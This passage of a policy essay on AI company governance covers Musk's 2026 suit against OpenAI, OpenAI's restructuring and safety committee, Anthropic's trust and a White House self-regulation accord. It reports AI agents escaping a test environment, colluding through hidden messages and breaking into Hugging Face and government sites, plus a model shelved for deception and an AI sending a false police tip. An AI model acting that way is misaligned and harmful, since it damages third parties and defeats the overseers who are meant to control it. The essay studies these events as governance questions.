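While Microsoft was discussing hiring Altman and most of his staff, Lightcap texted Altman and Nadella that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's shares. If employees had expected Microsoft to compensate them, leaving would have cost them far less than it seemed to at the time, and their threat to leave would have been more believable, whatever their motives. The exchange doesn't show that Microsoft agreed to pay, or that the people signing the letter knew payment was being discussed.

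The directors therefore faced a commercial partner that could afford to employ their entire workforce and was at least discussing the cost of replacing the employees' shares. Employees could leave for that partner whether they were motivated by loyalty, fear or greed. This supports a narrower version of the former directors' conclusion. A breakdown of trust led to the firing, and the partner's wealth made it possible for the staff to reverse the firing, whether or not any of them cared about profit.

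### The verdict of 18 May 2026

The jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once and dismissed the claims. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026), the jurors found that the statute of limitations barred both of Musk's main claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. His third claim, that Microsoft had aided the breach, also failed.

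Musk filed his complaint on 5 August 2024 and amended it on 14 November 2024 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). According to devtake, the cut-off dates for his three claims were 5 August 2021, 5 August 2022 and 14 November 2021, two or three years before those filings. The jury had to decide whether the claims arose before those dates. The directors fired Altman more than a year after the latest of them, so the jurors could reach their verdict without deciding whether the testimony about him was true.

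Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters that the finding confirmed the suit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", as Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports. The jury did not decide what Musk's motives were, whether OpenAI had broken a promise or whether Altman had deceived the directors. The judge had kept most evidence about the dangers of AI out of the trial and told the lawyers that the case was not about AI safety.

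A decision on the merits would have settled whether Musk's donations came with binding conditions and whether OpenAI broke them. It would not have answered the question Toner and McCauley raised, because a company can keep every promise to its donors and still have a board too weak to dismiss its chief executive. More relevant to their question was the remedy Musk sought, which was to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts. The judge could have enforced such an order even if the staff had signed another letter.

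## New company structures and the return of industry self-rule, late 2025 to December 2026

By the time a jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026, OpenAI had replaced the structure under which its directors fired Altman. It had a larger board, a stronger safety committee and much more capable models, so the arguments made in 2024 could be tested against what happened next.

Both sides' arguments imply predictions, though neither side had made formal ones. If Toner and McCauley were right, OpenAI's safeguards would weaken as more money came to depend on its products, safety staff would lose arguments about schedules, and the public would often hear of failures late and from outsiders. If Taylor and Summers were right, the new board would use its powers when necessary, Altman would cooperate, and OpenAI would support serious regulation.

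The former directors claimed only that self-governance is unreliable. An unreliable safeguard still works some of the time, so a single delayed model is only slight evidence against their claim. It would be much stronger evidence if a company kept to a safeguard when doing so was expensive and no official or outside researcher was pressing it to.

### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI first planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began reviewing the plan in October 2024, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). After she and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, intervened, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity.

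OpenAI's restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The commercial arm became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI abolished the caps on investors' returns and gave the foundation ordinary shares. The foundation owns about 26% of the company, a stake that Taylor (2025) valued at about $130 billion in *Built to benefit everyone*. Microsoft received 27%, worth around $135 billion (Fortune, 2025).

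The foundation owns about a quarter of the company but controls it through a special class of shares, which gives the foundation's board the sole power to appoint all the company's directors and the power to remove them.

OpenAI also made detailed promises about safety in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI created in May 2024, belongs to the foundation, not the company. It can order changes to a model or halt its release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings.

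California can hold OpenAI to these promises. Either side can take a dispute to the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither can end the agreement alone. The foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or gives up its exclusive right to appoint the company's directors. The agreement does not let Bonta's office halt a model, so OpenAI's own committee still makes that decision, though OpenAI can no longer quietly abolish the committee.

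This history supports Toner and McCauley more than Taylor and Summers. OpenAI would have dropped the charity's control over the business if two public officials had not persuaded it otherwise. They could intervene because OpenAI had started as a charity. An AI company founded as an ordinary business would have had no attorney general supervising its mission.

The new arrangement improves on the 2023 one in a way that supports the sitting directors' case. The old board's strongest power was to dismiss the chief executive, and using it set off a staff revolt. Delaying one model is a much smaller step, and few employees would resign over it. But if the foundation wanted to remove Altman, nothing in the agreement would stop the staff from threatening to leave again.

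### Who decides whether to release a model

OpenAI wrote its own rules, the Preparedness Framework, for deciding when a model is safe to release. The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, and the final decision belongs to Altman or someone designated in his place (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The Safety and Security Committee can then delay a release until the company resolves the committee's concerns, according to OpenAI (2025).

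The memorandum provides for a contract between the foundation and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over safety matters, which seems to be more than a chance to object. OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which decisions count as safety matters, so outsiders cannot tell how often Altman needs the committee's consent.

The committee has used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had formally asked for delays twice, that its requests for more data had delayed other models, and that nobody had resisted. This is good evidence for Taylor and Summers, since Kolter was under oath and described a check that had worked repeatedly without a public dispute. But he did not give enough detail to show whether the delays set OpenAI back a few days or made it miss an important commercial launch.

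Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and advocates who had opposed the restructuring, checked OpenAI's record against its promises in September and found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The committee consists of part-time directors, so it probably depends on OpenAI's employees for most of what it knows. Kolter is entitled to everything the company's directors regularly receive and to any additional safety information they get. Under those terms, he has no right to hear about a problem that management doesn't tell the directors about. The old board had a similar problem when it learned about ChatGPT from Twitter.

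Almost all of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in such a position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The agreement requires these directors to take annual training on their duties to the mission. In July 2026, OpenAI added to both boards two directors who each run a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

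Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, was more optimistic, telling LAist that the deal was meant to give the committee a "pretty active role". But culture may matter as much as the legal terms. Toner told 80,000 Hours that Silicon Valley tends to treat a founder or chief executive as a genius and to expect the board to cheer them on.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's shares began trading publicly on 19 November 2026, almost exactly three years after the 2023 firing. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed to have five trustees, can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors.

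| | OpenAI in November 2023 | OpenAI since October 2025 | Anthropic at its listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The nonprofit board chose its own members | The foundation's board chooses all the company's directors | The trust chooses four, and the founders control the vote on three |
| Financial interest of the body in control | The charity owned about 2% and all profits above the caps | The foundation owns about 26% | The trustees have none |
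| Who decides a release | Management, under the board's general authority | The chief executive or a delegate, though the committee can halt it | The prospectus doesn't clearly say |

Anthropic's trustees are more detached from the company's profits than OpenAI's foundation, whose wealth rises and falls with the share price. But Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, described the arrangement to Stokel-Walker as "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He knew of no explicit rule requiring management to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

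The founders' votes protect Anthropic from outside shareholders who want faster growth, but they do less to protect it from the founders or from employees who would side with the founders in a dispute. If the four directors chosen by the trust voted to dismiss a popular chief executive, they would have a majority, as OpenAI's four directors did. After a stock listing, staff could also lose less money by walking out, because they could sell their shares on the market once any restrictions end, whereas OpenAI's employees in November 2023 were waiting for a private share sale.

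### The break-in of July 2026

OpenAI's new structure faced its hardest test while the company was measuring how well unreleased models could hack. Software agents running on the models got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Not For Private Gain. Around 700 of them joined the attack, running code on Hugging Face's servers, stealing credentials and copying private software. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems.

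OpenAI had several chances to stop this:

- A team noticed agents communicating on an improvised message board as early as May, but did not understand how serious it was.
- On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the hacking tests but advised that stopping them "was not required".
- On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later.
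- OpenAI had tools for monitoring the models' reasoning, but did not run them on these tests.

OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible for the attack, and by then Hugging Face had disclosed it and reported it to the police. This is close to what the former directors' argument would predict.

A New York Times investigation also found evidence, missing from their Economist essay, that a commercial schedule had overridden safety concerns. Görgen (2026) summarises the findings in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*. Months before the break-in, employees warned management that nobody was adequately monitoring the new models during testing, and were told that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. Research groups without investors have deadlines too, so a rushed schedule doesn't prove that profit was the motive. But this evidence links business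 pressure to weak safeguards much more directly than anything the essay said about Altman's honesty.

The public doesn't know whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about the earlier warnings. The committee's power to halt a release would not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI hadn't released the models. The committee also oversees safety during development, but it can act only on problems it hears about. OpenAI assigned it to oversee the investigation after the attack.

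The laws passed in 2025 might not have helped much either. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. Not For Private Gain describes it as narrower than the Preparedness Framework, because it mostly covers models that OpenAI makes available to outsiders. The new framework also says only that the company "may solicit and obtain input" from third parties. SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its own published framework, so OpenAI had a reason to promise less in the document that carries penalties. This is a problem for Toner's proposal to let companies write their own safety plans and then hold them to those plans.

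Corporate structure may have mattered less than how companies tested their models. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic had reported four cases of its Claude models accessing other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta had disclosed a similar incident. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have very different boards, yet all three had incidents, though OpenAI's was arguably the most serious.

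More incidents came to light in September. OpenAI had learned in August that one of its agents had broken into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health system, but it did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it wrote to a public mailbox. Transluce, an independent laboratory, discovered that OpenAI's agents had also accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission without the company noticing. Altman responded to criticism of the delays by saying that "we have not been as fast as we would have liked."

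California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the Hugging Face attack foreseeable, as the Los Angeles Times reported. The allegation has not been proven. External regulation differs from a board committee because the state can take OpenAI to court without the agreement of its directors, investors or staff. But the suit came four months after the attack, too late to protect Hugging Face.

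### Delays, assessors and a new director

OpenAI responded in August by slowing its model training and announcing new safeguards. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. A month later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

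OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to release the flagship model it shelved. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that the company was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. Shelving the model at that moment is the best public example of OpenAI putting its own standards ahead of a launch.

The decision is not a clean test of self-governance, because the break-in had already drawn scrutiny from journalists, researchers and governments. Another failure would have been very expensive, so caution may have served the investors too. OpenAI's loss from the decision was also limited, since it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Jain credits the company's own tests, which leaves unclear whether the committee had to intervene.

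The AI companies also began to let outsiders watch them work. In October, Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. These assessors resemble the auditors Toner proposed in 2024, except that the AI companies chose them and no federal authority licenses them.

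A dispute at OpenAI shows why that difference might matter. On 1 October the company dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had been a point of contact for an independent evaluator investigating the break-in. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", and all three deny going beyond their jobs. Koch and two co-authors, all of whom support AI whistleblowers, argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that a company under voluntary rules shares only what it wants to. The public evidence can't settle who was right about the dismissals, but even if OpenAI was, the researchers' colleagues may now hesitate to answer an assessor's questions.

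In September 2026, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano to the foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee. He had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later advised the US government on AI safety. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer but isn't one of its directors. The appointment seems to satisfy OpenAI's promise to the attorneys general that, by late October, someone besides Kolter would serve only on the foundation's board.

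Christiano was one of the safety experts the old board considered in 2023, when, by Toner's account, Altman stalled. Three years later, OpenAI gave Christiano a seat and a share in the power to halt releases. That is a real improvement in self-governance, and Taylor and Summers could fairly credit it to the board they helped rebuild.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that neither the AI industry in general nor OpenAI was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and described these numbers as subjective and imprecise.

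He thought developers could do a lot to improve matters on their own, by slowing down when necessary and sharing evidence about risks. But he believed that an acceptable level of risk would require coordination within and between countries. He asked the world to judge AI companies by "externally verifiable behavior and results". His statement is close to Toner and McCauley's argument that voluntary effort is valuable but not enough. He also wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

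### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a short voluntary agreement. "Super intelligence" was Trump's preferred term for AI. Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI, alongside the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, had reported an August meeting at the White House where officials and AI companies tried to end the confusion over how the government would regulate the most advanced models.

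The companies agreed to four layers of protection:

1. Internal controls watch what a model can do and how it behaves during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. A committee of independent directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

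The companies also promised to meet regularly to agree on safety standards. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote an acknowledgment that it may later "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

The accord includes no penalty for a company that breaks it. Trump called it "morally binding", and House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" without describing any. The auditors report to the company's own directors, and Görgen pointed out that no public authority receives the reports or can impose sanctions. Existing law still applies. If a company falsely told customers that an independent auditor had approved its controls, for example, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might treat the claim as deceptive, but it would be punishing the company for false advertising, not for missing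 the audit.

Supporters, including Trump adviser David Sacks, saw the accord as a sign that the industry was taking responsibility. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei was more guarded and called the accord "a start".

Speed is a better argument for the accord than public confidence, because Congress had passed no comparable law and companies can adopt the four layers without waiting for one. A cautious company may also lose business to a careless one, and an agreement among competitors helps with that problem, which no single board can solve. The companies had complained for weeks that antitrust law made it risky to coordinate on safety. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, described the accord's approval of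 regular meetings as something like "a soft antitrust waiver".

Austin worried that officials could withdraw this approval whenever they disliked what the companies agreed to. The FTC's chairman attended the signing and revealed the next morning that his agency was investigating several of the signatories. Trump then appointed him to a new Super Intelligence Force, which manages the government's relationship with the same companies. Trump had also threatened AI companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow down, so a company might reasonably wonder whether the administration would welcome a joint decision to do so.

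The accord would have solved part of the problem that OpenAI's directors faced in 2023. An outside auditor who reported to them could have told them about the skipped review in India. An auditor might also have discovered in June 2026 that OpenAI was not monitoring its hacking tests. But the accord does nothing for directors who learn something alarming but lack the power to act on it. It also doesn't require anyone to tell the public, Congress or the company whose servers are about to be attacked.

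Brockman's signature also drew criticism because, Görgen writes, OpenAI employees had told the New York Times that he was responsible for day-to-day security decisions. Under the accord, the signers promise to set up checks on their own decisions. This gives an independent enforcer more to do, but it isn't necessarily a flaw, because any company's leaders have to carry out its safety measures.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were meanwhile planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, an industry body that would coordinate safety tests and incident reporting from early 2027. They modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Austin objected that this model works only because the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it, and that the AI body would have no supervisor. With such a supervisor, the arrangement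 would be a compromise between the 2024 positions, because the industry would write detailed rules and a public agency could overrule it.

The government kept a fully hands-off approach for about three weeks. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police and improperly interacted with government websites. The Super Intelligence Force responded that AI companies had to report security incidents and repair any harm, and that this process "is not optional". VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, called the warning a striking assertion of federal authority so soon after Trump had approved a voluntary system, but they did not identify any law behind it.

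### Changed positions

OpenAI's position on regulation changed more than anyone else's. In 2024, Taylor and Summers had pointed to voluntary commitments as evidence that the company took safety seriously, and OpenAI had opposed California's SB 1047. On 9 September 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that AI-accelerated research "demands more than voluntary commitments". He asked Congress for mandatory testing, independent assessment and incident reporting, most of which Toner had proposed two years earlier. He admitted that AI companies "largely set their own rules" for the most serious risks and wanted democratically accountable standards instead.

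He also endorsed four California bills, including one on standards for AI auditors, and acknowledged that OpenAI had previously declined to support some of them. All four had already passed the legislature, so OpenAI risked little by endorsing them, though the endorsements could still influence the governor. Lehane wanted the federal rules to apply only to the handful of companies building the most capable models, which partly addresses the old suspicion that OpenAI wanted regulation to keep small competitors out.

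Altman sounded less eager to wait for governments and, according to Görgen, told employees that the AI companies would have to create their standards body without the government's help. He called employee-like access for independent evaluators "a great idea", and said OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Perhaps he thought shareholders would make those decisions harder, which was the former directors' point about profit. In October he said the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Austin replied that nobody had elected Altman to make that choice.

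Taylor still trusts a capable board. When he welcomed Christiano in September, he told the OpenAI Foundation that the appointment would strengthen the directors' oversight. But when a lawyer asked him at the trial in May whether the foundation had staff working on AI safety research, he had answered that it was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He may have meant only that researchers work for the company, but it was an odd description from the chair of both boards, because the agreement with California gives the foundation's committee authority over the company on safety.

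Toner continued her policy work at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where she was interim executive director by September 2025, according to Axios' *Helen Toner on the AI risk "you could not really talk about"* (2025). In their testimony for the 2026 trial, she and McCauley explained why they had fired Altman and did not revise their 2024 case for regulation.
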